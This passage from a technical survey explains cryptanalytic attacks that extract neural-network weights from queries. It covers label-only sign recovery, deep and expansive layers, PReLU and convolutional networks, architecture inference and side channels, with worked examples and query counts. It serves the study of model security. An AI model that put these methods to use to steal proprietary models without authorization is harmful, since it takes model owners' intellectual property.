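In September 2026 the same three researchers published *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, which extracts trained networks from labels without any information from inside the network. Their main change is to how the attacker recovers the signs. The earlier method moves along the boundary until a later neuron switches, which takes many queries and requires the attacker to tell real bends from measurement errors. The new method uses only the dual points and boundary directions already collected for the signatures.

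The perpendicular to the decision boundary includes a contribution from the target neuron's own weights only on the active side of a crease, so the perpendicular on that side should tend to align more closely, in either direction, with the neuron's signature. The table shows this effect in the two-input classifier. It gives the squared cosine of the angle between the first neuron's signature, (1, 2), and the perpendiculars at its two dual points.

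| Dual point | Perpendicular, active side | Squared cosine | Perpendicular, inactive side | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1/2) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| (−4/3, 5/3) | (1, 1) | 0.9 | (1, −1) | 0.1 |

Both dual points give the right answer. In larger networks a single comparison is unreliable, so the attacker averages over many.

Two corrections make the method work in deep and trained networks. Earlier layers stretch some directions and shrink others, which distorts the angles, so the attacker first converts the perpendiculars into the coordinates of the target layer's input. In trained networks, many neurons in a layer point in similar directions, so a perpendicular can line up with the target neuron's signature just because other neurons have similar signatures. The attacker therefore gives less weight to directions that many other signatures share.

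With these corrections, and assuming about half the neurons are active, the researchers calculate that about 45 dual points per neuron are enough. They compared this with boundary walking on an MNIST network that has five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 dual points per neuron and exact values for everything already extracted:

| Hidden layer | Signs tested | Right with cosines | Right with boundary walking |
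|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 105 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 85 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 80 |
| 5 | 126 | 123 | 67 |

The four errors all had low confidence, and a further check corrected them. The check relies on the perpendicular on the inactive side being a combination of the other active neurons' weight vectors. Once the attacker knows which neurons are inactive, the weight vectors of the remaining ones may span too few directions to produce the perpendicular on the active side. If so, one dual point is enough to determine the sign. In a contractive first layer, such as one with 128 neurons and 784 inputs, the check always works without any known signs.

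An expansive first layer would need the statistical version. If it has four times as many neurons as inputs, the same formulas give about 150 dual points per neuron instead of 45. This figure rests on idealised assumptions, and the researchers did not test an expansive layer, but it agrees with the Neuron Wiggle estimates that width makes recovering signs slower but not impossible.

Most of the remaining difficulty was in the signatures, because some groups of dual points fit a common hyperplane without belonging to a single neuron of the target layer. Liu and colleagues had met one form of this problem with raw outputs, where a deeper neuron looks like one from the target layer. With labels, the common hyperplane can also be the decision boundary itself. In the two-input example, (−4/3, 5/3) and (−7/3, 8/3) belong to different neurons, but both lie on the boundary piece x₁ + x₂ = 1/3, so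 an attacker who draws a line through them may mistake that piece for a neuron's crease. The attacker can reject such candidates by comparing them with the measured boundary directions. To reject false neurons from deeper layers, the attacker picks a new point where the candidate crease should meet the decision boundary and checks whether the boundary bends there.

To find the weights missing from other signatures, the attacker first follows the crease, as in the 2020 attack, while also staying on the decision boundary. If the previous-layer neuron for a missing weight is never active on the crease, the attacker uses cross-layer extraction to find that weight from the next layer's dual points.

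The researchers extracted four networks with 784 inputs, 10 outputs, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. They compared each copy's labels with the original's on 100,000 normally distributed random inputs.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Dual points | Queries | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 2^32.3 | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 2^36.6 | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 2^32.3 | 100.000% |
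| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 2^36.6 | 99.744% |

The extraction recovered every neuron except those active on 1% or fewer of random inputs, and each recovered signature was accurate to within about 10⁻⁵. The missing neurons and rounding errors may explain the remaining disagreements. The random inputs look like noise, so the figures don't directly measure agreement on images.

Almost all of the work is collecting the dual points, each of which takes about 265,000 queries. The networks with four hidden layers needed about 5.3 billion queries for 13,546 parameters, or roughly 390,000 per parameter, and those with six needed about 100 billion. The 2020 attack, which had access to raw outputs, used fewer than 100 queries per parameter on its 80-40-20-1 network. The later calculations were fast by comparison, with signature recovery taking 25 seconds for the smaller MNIST network and just over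 an hour for the larger one.

These networks are much narrower than their inputs and have at most six hidden layers. The researchers found no persistent neurons in any of them, so the attack has not yet been tested on recovering one from queries alone.

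## Recovering weights when the attacker controls too few directions

By 2024, attackers who read raw outputs could recover signatures in only about the first three hidden layers of a network. Liu and colleagues attribute this limit to two faults in the 2020 method. In deeper layers, most critical points give too few equations to determine a neuron's weights, because inactive neurons in earlier layers restrict the directions in which the attacker can move the layer's input. The method also mistakes neurons from deeper layers for neurons of the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues' fixes extend extraction through eight hidden layers, but only in networks without an expansive layer. The attack most relevant to width targets a different activation, the PReLU.

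### Intersecting incomplete solutions

When the equations at a critical point have many solutions, the 2020 method picks one of them and usually gets a wrong signature. Liu and colleagues keep all the solutions, which include the true weights up to scale. Another critical point of the same neuron, with different neurons active in earlier layers, gives a different set that also contains the true weights. The attacker therefore looks for solutions common to both sets.

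Take again the neuron with weights (2, −1, 3, 4, −2) from five neurons in the previous layer. At critical point A, neurons 1, 2 and 4 of that layer are active, but the attacker can cause only two independent changes in their outputs. The partial signature could then be (1 + t, −0.5 − t, 2 + t) for any number t. Suppose that at another critical point neurons 1 to 4 are active and the attacker has enough control to obtain (2, −1, 3, 4). If both points belong to the same neuron, some scale factor λ must make the shared entries agree:

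1 + t = 2λ, −0.5 − t = −λ, 2 + t = 4λ.

Adding the first two equations gives λ = 0.5, so t = 0. The third equation then becomes 2 = 2. The attacker didn't need it to find t, so it serves as a check that both points come from the same neuron. If the second point came from another neuron and had 1, 2 and 2 as the same three entries, the first two equations would give λ = 1/6 and t = −5/6, and the third would not hold.

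Liu and colleagues merge two critical points only if they have at least one spare equation of this kind. Let k and m be the numbers of free coefficients at the two points (1 and 0 in the example), and let ℓ be the number of previous-layer neurons that are active at both. There are ℓ equations for the k + m free coefficients and the scale factor, so the condition is

ℓ > 1 + k + m.

In the fourth layer of an MNIST network with eight neurons per hidden layer, intersections raised the share of usable critical points from about 6% to at least 90%. Intersecting three sets at a time would make more points usable but slow the attack considerably, so all the published results use pairs.

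The pairwise version can fail when the layer is wide, as in the earlier example with 100 input dimensions and 400 first-layer neurons. If half of the neurons are active at any input point, pairs stop working once the first layer has more than about 2.7 neurons per input dimension, and the attacker has to intersect larger groups.

### Removing neurons from deeper layers

Liu and colleagues test whether a candidate's crease continues where it should, which removes many of the unwanted critical points but not all. Any point that fails must belong to a deeper neuron, and the attacker can use it as evidence against other points. If a group of merged points also merges with rejected points, the whole group probably comes from a deeper layer.

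The attacker first discards every group less than a tenth as large as the largest one. The attacker then discards any remaining group whose merges with rejected points number more than a tenth of its size, or more than a fifth in networks with 16 neurons per layer. Even one such merge is enough to discard a group that is still missing at least half of its weights. Points of a deeper neuron merge only when all the neurons in between are in the same state, so deeper groups tend to be small and incomplete.

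These rules can fail when only one neuron in the target layer is active at some input. Everything after that layer then depends on that neuron alone, so a deeper neuron's critical point there gives the same signature as the active neuron. Liu and colleagues encountered two such cases. Still, with 3,000 critical points, the filters left only true neurons in the fourth layer of the MNIST network. The one neuron they missed was always inactive.

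Width helps the attacker at this step. The creases of a wide layer cut the input space into smaller regions, so two critical points of a deeper neuron less often have the same active neurons. Liu and colleagues attacked the fourth layer of a network with 784 inputs and sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons. They found 189 groups of at least three points among 100,000 critical points, and only three small groups came from deeper layers.

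However, the computation needed to find the intersections grows at least with the square of the number of points. Liu and colleagues suggest running a quick filter first. When a critical point belongs to a deeper neuron, each apparent weight is a sum over many paths through the layers in between, so the apparent weights vary more than real ones do. Discarding the points whose apparent weights had the highest variance raised the share of points belonging to the fourth layer from about 12% to as much as 26%. They calculate that this would make merging about five times faster, but their hardware could not process enough points to measure the speedup.

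### Eight hidden layers

Small errors in one layer's weights grow in the next, so Liu and colleagues also changed how the attack handles rounding. Each recovered neuron has an arbitrary scale, and in one layer the scales ranged from 0.56 to 162. Equations whose columns differ this much in scale magnify errors. Rescaling the columns to a common range made the third layer's partial weights about ten times more precise and increased the share of merged critical points from 88.9% to 96.2%.

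The attack also refines the finished weights using only critical points where the output bends sharply, because an attacker can locate those more exactly. It takes these points from the large pool collected at the start. Foerster and colleagues had found that the separate search in the 2020 attack made refinement 33 times slower than finding the signatures.

Liu and colleagues tested three networks with eight hidden layers each. They first attacked each layer separately, assuming the earlier layers were known, and then ran the whole attack using only queries.

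| Network | Signatures, earlier layers known | Whole attack, queries alone | Hidden layers recovered from queries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3072 inputs, 8 neurons per layer | 27 h 38 min, 2^29.7 queries | 19 h 31 min, 2^29.8 queries | 8 |
| MNIST, 784 inputs, 8 neurons per layer | 2 h 6 min, 2^27.6 queries | 1 h 47 min, 2^28.1 queries | 8 |
| MNIST, 784 inputs, 16 neurons per layer | 11 h 17 min, 2^28.5 queries | stopped in layer 7 | 6 |

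The abstract's claim that the attack consistently extracts at least eight layers is therefore true, using queries alone, only for the networks with eight neurons per layer. In the network with 16 neurons per layer, the attack found 12 of the 16 signatures in the seventh layer, but not precisely enough to start recovering the signs. When the earlier layers were already known, it recovered at least 93% of the weights that matter in each of the deeper layers. The fourth layer took 40 minutes, whereas Foerster and colleagues had found 6 of 16 neurons there in more than 36 hours.

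For the two networks on which the attack finished, Liu and colleagues report recovering 99.9% and 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output. These percentages mostly reflect the first layer, which has most of the weights (6,272 of about 6,700 in the MNIST network). In that network, the attack recovered only 85% to 93% per layer from the fifth layer on.

The missing weights affect about a quarter of all inputs. On the rest, the copy's relative error was at most 0.003% for the MNIST network and 0.04% for the CIFAR-10 network. These inputs have coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, and hardly any inputs in that range are images.

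More queries would recover some of the missing weights, but not all. A weight is unreachable if the previous-layer neuron it comes from is inactive all along the crease of the neuron it goes to. Such a weight can still matter, because both neurons can be active together elsewhere. In the MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, one unreachable weight in the seventh layer matters on 11% of inputs. Doubling the number of critical points to 6,000 raised the share of unaffected inputs only from 74.1% to 74.8%. In the 16-neuron network, which had no unreachable weights, the same change raised it from 71.4% to 79.5%. Both comparisons assume the earlier layers are known. The label-only attack of September 2026 can find unreachable weights from the creases of the next layer, but Liu and colleagues' attack does not use that method.

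None of these networks has an expansive layer, meaning one wider than its input. The first hidden layer has 784 or 3072 inputs and at most 16 neurons, and the later layers have the same width. The results show that an attacker can make up for control lost to inactive neurons, but not whether an attack would work on an expansive layer.

### Several outputs do not add directions

A classifier with ten classes returns ten raw outputs for each query, but the extra outputs don't give more independent equations at a critical point. Abad and colleagues point out that the gradient differences for all the outputs are multiples of the same vector. If a neuron with weights (1, 2) feeds two outputs with outgoing weights 2 and −3, the differences are (2, 4) and (−3, −6), and the second gives no new information about the direction.

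For deeper layers, Abad and colleagues therefore also intersect the solutions from several places. The extra outputs improve precision, because rounding errors disturb each row differently and a singular value decomposition (a standard way to split a matrix into its strongest directions) finds the one direction that best fits all the rows. If it finds two strong directions instead of one, the attacker knows that more than one neuron switched.

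In Abad and colleagues' tests with 32-bit arithmetic, combining the rows instead of using only one reduced the error in the estimated direction 13-fold for random weights and 18-fold for trained ones, without extra queries. The table compares their estimator with the 2020 one.

| 32-bit arithmetic | Queries per neuron | Median of the largest error, random weights | Median of the largest error, trained weights |
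|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 estimator | about 6,200 | 0.0075 | 0.0041 |
| All outputs combined | 1,570 | 0.0028 | 0.0008 |

For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the columns of the same matrix are multiples of the neuron's outgoing weights. These columns recur at all of the neuron's critical points, just as the rows do for a first-layer neuron. An attacker might hope to start from the output and work backwards, leaving fewer layers for the forward attack.

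Abad and colleagues explain that this fails because the attacker would need the last hidden layer's values to find the output biases and the signs of the outgoing weights. If that layer has more neurons than the network has outputs, as in most classifiers, many different sets of values give the same outputs. Their experiments test only signature estimation, and every hidden layer is much narrower than its input.

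### Sorting critical points before measuring them

Liu and colleagues compute a signature at every critical point and then work out which points belong together. Most of the points come from layers the attacker isn't ready to attack, so much of this work is wasted. Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, sort the points first, using three parallel lines in a common plane.

The crease of a first-layer neuron is flat, so it meets any plane in a straight line. If the three parallel lines are evenly spaced, the middle crossing lies halfway between the outer two. Suppose the lines are at the heights x₂ = −1, 0.25 and 1.5. A first-layer neuron with the crease x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 crosses them at x₁ = 4, 1.5 and −1, and 1.5 is the average of 4 and −1. The second-layer neuron from the 2020 attack receives 2u + 3v − 6, where u = ReLU(x₁) and v = ReLU(x₂). It crosses the lines at x₁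 = 3, 2.625 and 0.75. The average of 3 and 0.75 is 1.875, not 2.625, so the crease has bent and the neuron belongs to a deeper layer.

The attacker can check the alignment by arithmetic alone, and then needs to measure little more than one signature per first-layer neuron. For a network with d₀ inputs and N hidden neurons, d₁ of them in the first layer, this reduces the number of queries from order N·log N·d₀ to order d₁·d₀.

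The same method works on the second layer wherever all the first-layer neurons are active, because the first layer is then a single affine map. Second-layer creases are straight there, while deeper ones still bend. Duan and Tang require the network to have more input dimensions than first-layer neurons for this step. If the first layer has more neurons than input dimensions, there may be no input at which every neuron is active. With 100 input dimensions and 400 neurons whose active sides are random, the chance that such an input exists is about one in 10²⁴.

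On a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons, signature extraction took 1.7% of the earlier time for the first hidden layer and 3.7% for the second. Query counts fell to 3.2% and 0.1% of their earlier values. In Liu and colleagues' extraction of a network with this architecture, the first two layers took 19 of the 103 minutes spent on signatures, so the method speeds up the easier part of the attack. It does not supply missing equations in deeper layers, and no layer of the test network was expansive.

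### Activations that never block their input

A ReLU loses information by turning every negative number into zero. Two common variants let some of it through. Both pass positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a slope s:

P(z) = z if z > 0, and s·z otherwise.

In a Leaky ReLU, s is a small fixed number such as 0.01. In a PReLU (parametric ReLU), the network learns s during training, so the attacker has to recover it too. A network built from either is still piecewise linear, with a crease wherever a neuron's input is zero.

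Leaky ReLUs preserve rank. Inside a linear region, a layer of ordinary ReLUs multiplies the signals by a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, and each zero can remove a direction. With Leaky ReLUs, the diagonal contains ones and 0.01s. No diagonal entry is zero, so the matrix is invertible, and multiplying by an invertible matrix never lowers rank.

In the earlier network, the first layer produces u and v from x₁ and x₂, and the second-layer neurons receive u + v and u − v. At the input (2, −1), a ReLU holds v at zero, so the attacker has one degree of freedom. A Leaky ReLU makes v equal to −0.01, and increasing x₂ by 1 changes the second layer's inputs by 0.01 and −0.01. This change is small but independent of the one x₁ causes, so the attacker keeps both degrees of freedom.

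In the CIFAR-10 classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked, only about 68 of a possible 256 degrees of freedom remain from the fifth layer on. With Leaky ReLUs and full-rank weight matrices, all 256 would remain in every layer after the first. However, the attack would lose precision, because a signal that passes through four inactive neurons shrinks by a factor of 10⁸.

Biswas and colleagues compared the two activations in October 2026, using networks with four hidden layers and a Leaky ReLU slope of 0.01. The table shows how many neurons in the deepest hidden layer their program recovered up to scale and sign. The ranges cover eight runs with different random seeds, but the CIFAR-10 figures come from single runs.

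| Hidden layers | Training data | ReLU | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-8-8-8 | synthetic | 4–5 of 8 | 2–5 of 8 |
| 16-16-16-8 | synthetic | 0 of 8 | 0–1 of 8 |
| 64-64-64-64 | synthetic | 0 of 64 | 51–57 of 64 |
| 256-256-256-64 | CIFAR-10 | 0 of 64 | 58 of 64 |

The rank argument predicts the gap in the larger networks, but the experiment exaggerates what an attacker could do. The program is built on the code for the 2025 label-only attack and, like that code, reads gradients and hidden activations from inside the network. It also uses the true weights of the earlier layers.

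The program accepts a ReLU neuron only if the equations have essentially one solution, but it accepts a Leaky ReLU neuron if the candidate weights are close enough to the true ones, which an attacker could not check.

The stricter rule may account for some of the zeros. If a neuron in the previous layer is never active, its column in the equations is all zeros. Its weight can then take any value, so the equations have more than one solution and the program rejects the candidate. In the three synthetic ReLU networks, from smallest to largest, Biswas and colleagues found zero, one and two third-layer neurons that stayed inactive on every input they tried. Ito and colleagues point out that an attacker can ignore such neurons without harming the attack, so a better acceptance rule might have recovered some of the ReLU neurons too.

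Recovering the network also takes more than finding its neurons' directions. For the CIFAR-10 network with Leaky ReLUs, the program found the directions of 807 of the 832 hidden neurons, but it got about half of the signs right, no better than guessing, and the rebuilt network agreed with the original on 58% of images. In every network in the table, the layers after the first are no wider than their inputs, and the CIFAR-10 networks have no expansive layers, so the comparison is evidence about depth rather than width.

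### Expansive PReLU networks

If a layer has d inputs and n neurons, with n greater than d, the attacker has at most d degrees of freedom whatever the activation, even one that preserves rank. In one respect a PReLU makes the shortage worse, because every neuron in the wide layer affects the next layer and the attacker has to find all n weights of a next-layer neuron at once. With ReLUs, about half of those weights have no effect at any one input.

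In 2025, *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* gave the first attack on PReLU networks. The attack works from raw outputs or from the probabilities of the most likely classes, and the tests included networks trained on MNIST. According to Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, existing PReLU attacks require every slope to be smaller than 1 and do not work on expansive networks. Their attack removes both restrictions and needs only class labels.

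The limit on slopes matters because nothing in the definition of a PReLU keeps the learned slope below 1. An attacker who knows that it is below 1 can take the steeper side of a neuron's crease as its positive side. Ma and colleagues remove the limit with a symmetry of PReLU networks that they call flip-and-scaling. Writing Pₛ for a PReLU with slope s, a neuron can change sides without changing its function because

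Pₛ(z) = −s · P₁⸝ₛ(−z) for every s other than 0.

A neuron with slope 2 on negative inputs turns an input of 3 into 3 and an input of −3 into −6. Reversing its weights and bias, changing its slope to 1/2, and multiplying its outgoing weights by −2 gives an equivalent neuron. The reversed neuron receives −3 and 3 and outputs −1.5 and 3, which become 3 and −6 when multiplied by −2. Every neuron with a slope above 1 therefore has an equivalent with a slope below 1, and an attacker who finds the slope for one orientation does not need to know which orientation the original network used. A ReLU has no such equivalent, because its slope is 0, which has no reciprocal.

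The obstacle in expansive networks is what Ma and colleagues call linear constraints on the internal states, which they count exactly. For a single wide layer, the count follows from basic linear algebra. In any one linear region, the layer's n outputs are affine functions of only d inputs, so if the weight matrix has full rank, the outputs satisfy n − d independent linear equations that do not depend on the next layer's weights.

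For example, suppose three PReLU neurons with slope 1/2 receive x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, and a neuron in the next layer receives y₁ + 2y₂ + y₃ − 4 from their outputs. Where all three are active, y₃ = y₁ + y₂ − 1, so adding any multiple of y₁ + y₂ − y₃ − 1 to the next neuron's input changes nothing. The attacker therefore can't distinguish the true weights (1, 2, 1) from (1, 2, 1) + t·(1, 1, −1) for any t in this region.

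Older methods look for a single weight vector that fits the equations, but when the attacker controls too few directions, a whole family of vectors fits. These methods also need to know which critical or dual points belong to the same neuron, and the attacker's limited control weakens the test for that. Once a PReLU layer has about twice as many neurons as inputs, any two dual points pass the pairwise test that Carlini and colleagues used in 2025. For a ReLU layer, the threshold was about 2.6 times as many neurons as inputs.

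The constraints change from one region to the next, and this gives the attacker a way out. Where x₁ is negative and the other two neurons are still active, y₁ equals x₁/2, so the constraint becomes y₃ = 2y₁ + y₂ − 1. The weights could now be any multiple of (1, 2, 1) plus any multiple of (2, 1, −1). To combine the two regions, the attacker uses the direction perpendicular to the next neuron's crease, which is (2, 3) in the first region and (1, 2) in the second. Each direction gives one equation for the weights:

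3w₁ − 2w₂ + w₃ = 0 and w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0.

Only multiples of (1, 2, 1) satisfy both. The example shows why different regions together can determine weights that no single region can. Ma and colleagues developed a signature recovery method that works under the constraints using only labels.

The table extends the count to a PReLU layer with 100 inputs. It assumes that half of the neurons would be active if they were ReLUs, that the equations are in general position, and that the attacker already knows which dual points belong together. By the count for labels in the previous section, m dual points in different regions give 99m − 1 equations, and the attacker needs n − 1.

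| Neurons in the layer | Constraints on active outputs, ReLU | Constraints on all outputs, PReLU | Dual points needed per next-layer neuron, PReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | none | 50 | 2 |
| 200 | about none | 100 | 3 |
| 400 | about 100 | 300 | 5 |

PReLU layers face the constraints as soon as they are wider than their input, while ReLU layers usually avoid them up to an expansion factor of about 2. An attack that works on a mildly expansive PReLU network has therefore overcome a problem that rarely arises in a ReLU network of the same shape.

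Ma and colleagues verified their attack on several hundred expansive PReLU networks, far more than the one or two used to test each ReLU attack. This is the strongest experimental evidence that making a layer wider than its input does not by itself protect a network, even when the attacker sees only labels. It is weaker evidence for any particular expansion factor, because the attacker must correctly group more dual points as the width grows.

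The result also doesn't carry over directly to ReLU networks. A wide ReLU layer hides the weights of neurons that are inactive at a given point, so the attacker needs extra points to observe them all. The attacker must also find the sign of every neuron that has more ReLU layers after it, because flipping the sign of a ReLU neuron's weights changes what it computes.

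## Convolutions, smooth activations and physical side channels

The attacks described so far target fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activations, such as PReLU. Researchers have extended extraction to convolutional layers, which image classifiers usually contain; to smooth activations, which have no creases and appear in many newer networks; and to networks running on devices that an attacker can hold and measure. In two of these cases, the extension changes how much protection a wide layer offers.

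### Wide layers with few weights

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the weights, adds up the products and a bias, and applies a ReLU. Each position counts as one neuron, whose weights are zero for all pixels outside the kernel. All neurons from the same kernel share the same weights and bias.

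LeNet-5 is a small image classifier from 1998. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, attacked a modern version with ReLUs. Its first layer slides six 5-by-5 kernels over a 32-by-32 image. Each kernel fits in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so the layer has 4,704 neurons for 1,024 inputs. Both convolutional layers are expansive, but they have very few parameters:

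| Convolutional layer | Inputs | Neurons | Expansion factor | Weights and biases | Weights and biases if fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 4,704 | 4.6 | 156 | 4.8 million |
| 2 | 1,176 | 1,600 | 1.4 | 2,416 | 1.9 million |

Weight sharing also reduces the number of unknown signs, because a kernel has the same sign at every position. The two layers have 6,304 neurons but only 22 kernels, so there are 22 signs to find.

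The first layer's width doesn't leave the attacker with too little control over the second layer either. A second-layer neuron has 150 weights, and its inputs depend on a 14-by-14 patch of the image. The attacker can therefore vary 196 pixels to find 150 weights, even though the first layer as a whole has 4.6 times as many neurons as inputs.

The shortage returns when a layer has many kernels. One of the classifiers in the power-analysis experiments described below has 32 kernels of 3 by 3 in each of its first two layers. A second-layer neuron has 288 weights, but only 75 input numbers affect it (5 × 5 pixels in three colours). By the count used for fully connected layers, the attacker needs at least four critical points to determine the weights. With half of the first-layer neurons active, any three points would seem consistent with one another, even if they came from different kernels.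 Weight sharing makes the points easier to collect, since they can come from any of the kernel's 1,024 positions, but the attacker still has to work out which points belong to the same kernel. LeNet-5 does not test this case because its first layer has only six kernels.

### Creases from max pooling

Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected the attacks on fully connected networks to work on convolutional ones without changes. But most convolutional networks also use pooling. After the ReLUs, LeNet-5 divides each kernel's outputs into 2-by-2 windows and passes on only the largest value in each window. This step, called max pooling, hides a neuron's crease wherever another neuron in its window is active, and creates a new crease wherever two neurons tie for the largest value.

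Suppose a kernel with weights (2, −1) slides along a row of four pixels. Its first two neurons receive 2x₁ − x₂ + b and 2x₂ − x₃ + b. The first neuron's crease is perpendicular to (2, −1, 0, 0). If the two neurons are in the same max-pooling window, they tie where 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ = 0, which is perpendicular to (2, −3, 1, 0). For an unknown kernel (a, c), the two directions have the forms (a, c, 0, 0) and (a, c − a, −c, 0). In both cases the positions of the zeros identify the neurons involved, and the other entries give c/a = −1/2.

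Chen, Tang and colleagues combine dual points from different neurons that share a kernel. A method that treats every neuron separately needs two dual points on the same crease. In a layer with 36 neurons and 54 possible ties, the attacker might have to collect 91 points before finding such a pair. If the attacker groups points by kernel instead, every point gives equations for the same few weights.

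Ties also reveal the kernel's sign, because the two tied neurons must have the largest value in their window. If the recovered kernel gives −5, −5, −1 and −3 for the four neurons, the tie is at the smallest value, so the attacker flips the kernel's sign. One dual point is therefore enough to find the sign of a whole kernel, without the votes that wide fully connected layers require.

### Grouping dual points faster

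Attackers who see only labels have to group dual points before combining them. The results reported for the 2025 label-only attack exclude the time this step takes. Chen, Tang and colleagues propose two faster tests.

The first is a rank test. Two dual points give four perpendiculars to the decision boundary, one on each side of each crease. If the points belong to different neurons, the four vectors are usually linearly independent and have rank 4. If they belong to the same neuron, its weight vector is a linear combination of the two vectors at each point, so the rank is at most 3. The 2025 test computes the rank of about 2d vectors, where d is the number of inputs to the layer.

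The second test compares estimates of the weight vectors. The attacker takes the perpendicular on one side and removes its component along the perpendicular on the other side. The result is close to the neuron's weight vector if the weight vector is nearly at right angles to the second perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions usually are. For random weights, the expected value of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true vector is at most 1/d. In the two-input classifier from the earlier examples, the first neuron's two dual points give the estimates (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, so the test would fail. In the first layer of a network with 3072 inputs, the average error was 0.003.

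For 2,000 dual points of that network, the rank test took 4.4 minutes and the estimates took 68 seconds. Chen, Tang and colleagues calculate that the 2025 test would have taken 847 hours. They then recovered signatures in two fully connected networks:

| Network | Hidden layer | Signatures recovered | Time | Estimated time with the 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 64-64-64-64-64-10 | 1 | 64 of 64 | 3 minutes | 55 minutes (measured) |
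| MNIST, 64-64-64-64-64-10 | 2 | 64 of 64 | 4.2 hours | 1,479 hours |
| MNIST, 64-64-64-64-64-10 | 3 | 26 of 64 | 6.6 hours | 1,080 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 3072-256-256-256-64-10 | 1 | 256 of 256 | 6.4 hours | 826,000 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 3072-256-256-256-64-10 | 2 | 238 of 256 | 4.2 hours | 94,000 hours |

The largest estimate extrapolates from 200 dual points on a computer with one GPU. The search for dual points in the CIFAR-10 network used gradients from inside the network. In both networks, the attack also used the true weights of all earlier layers, because the 2025 sign method made errors in the deeper layers of the MNIST network when Chen, Tang and colleagues ran it.

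Neither network has an expansive layer, and a wide layer would weaken both tests. When the attacker controls too few directions, the perpendiculars in the layer's coordinates are not unique, and Chen, Tang and colleagues use the shortest solution. In the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the perpendicular was not unique at 14% of the points, and the rank test recognised 89% of the pairs that belonged together, compared with 100% in the first two layers. In the earlier example with 100 inputs and 400 first-layer neurons, it would not be unique at practically any point, and the shortest solution would have only about half the squared length of the true perpendicular.

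### LeNet-5 from labels

For LeNet-5, Chen, Tang and colleagues used the estimates, whose zeros identify the neuron or the tie, and not the rank test. The attack recovered both convolutional layers from class labels alone, using its own results for the first layer to attack the second. They compare it with two earlier attacks on LeNet-5:

| Attack | Pooling | Attacker sees | Layers recovered | Queries | Hours |
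|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | max | labels | both | 2^30.96 | 12.7 |
| Earlier label attack | average | labels | second only | 2^32.34 | 190.8 |
| Earlier raw-output attack | max | raw outputs | both | 2^27.29 | 42.1 |

The times come from different computers, so the query counts are the better comparison. An attacker who sees only labels needs about 13 times as many queries as one who sees raw outputs. The largest error in any recovered weight was about 10⁻¹¹. Extracting a smaller network, with a single kernel in each of its two convolutional layers, took 1.5 hours and 2^28.35 queries.

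The attack used 2^30.96 queries, about 2.1 billion, to recover 2,572 parameters, or roughly 800,000 queries per parameter. It did not extract the 59,000 parameters in LeNet-5's fully connected layers. Those layers are contractive, so width should not be an obstacle there.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that another 2026 attack used raw outputs to extract deeper networks, modelled on the VGG family of image classifiers, one layer at a time.

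### Working out the architecture

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the kernel sizes, the number of kernels and the type of pooling. Liu, Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows only the number of inputs and outputs, and they infer the architecture from the directions that the attacker measures anyway.

In the four-pixel example, the direction (2, −1, 0, 0) has two non-zero entries in a row, so the kernel has size 2. Other neurons of the same kernel give (0, 2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −1), so the kernel moves one pixel at a time. In general, the attacker can work out the following:

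- Any direction whose non-zero entries cover only part of the image must come from a convolutional layer, because a fully connected neuron uses every input.
- The size of the non-zero block gives the kernel size, and the smallest distance between two blocks gives the step between positions.
- Blocks cut off at the edge of the image show that the layer pads the image with zeros.
- The number of different sets of values gives the number of kernels.
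- Ties show that the layer uses max pooling, and the distance between tied neurons gives the window size. If the layer uses average pooling, the next layer's directions contain blocks of repeated values.

Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, from raw outputs and from labels. For the smaller network with one kernel per layer, recovering the architecture from raw outputs took about 214,000 queries and 17 seconds. Fully recovering its weights took 1.5 million queries, including those 214,000, and 159 seconds. They also designed a network whose three convolutional layers differ in kernel size, stride, padding, number of kernels and pooling, and recovered its architecture from 700 critical points per layer. The attack still requires 64-bit arithmetic and ReLUs throughout.

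### Smooth activations

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation does not prevent extraction, although it removes the creases that the 2020 attack relies on. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, CRYPTO 2026) extended extraction to GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other functions.

Smooth activations such as GELU are nearly linear except in a narrow range. GELU differs from the ReLU by only about 0.0000014 at inputs of 5 and −5. Attackers can therefore compare the nearly linear zones on either side of the range, much as earlier attacks compare the two sides of a crease. They can also use higher derivatives to measure the curve in between. Asselineau and colleagues report that several of these activations make signatures easier to recover than ReLUs do. An attacker can also identify which activation a network uses.

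### Listening to the ReLUs

Query attacks struggle with wide layers largely because the attacker doesn't know which neuron switched or on which side it is active. Coqueret and colleagues get this information by recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it runs the network on an input. A clustering method then sorts the recordings of each ReLU into active and inactive. The method works even when the ReLU's code always takes the same time to run, and it needs no labelled recordings from a second device.

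This lets the attacker deal with each neuron separately, even when the network returns only a class label:

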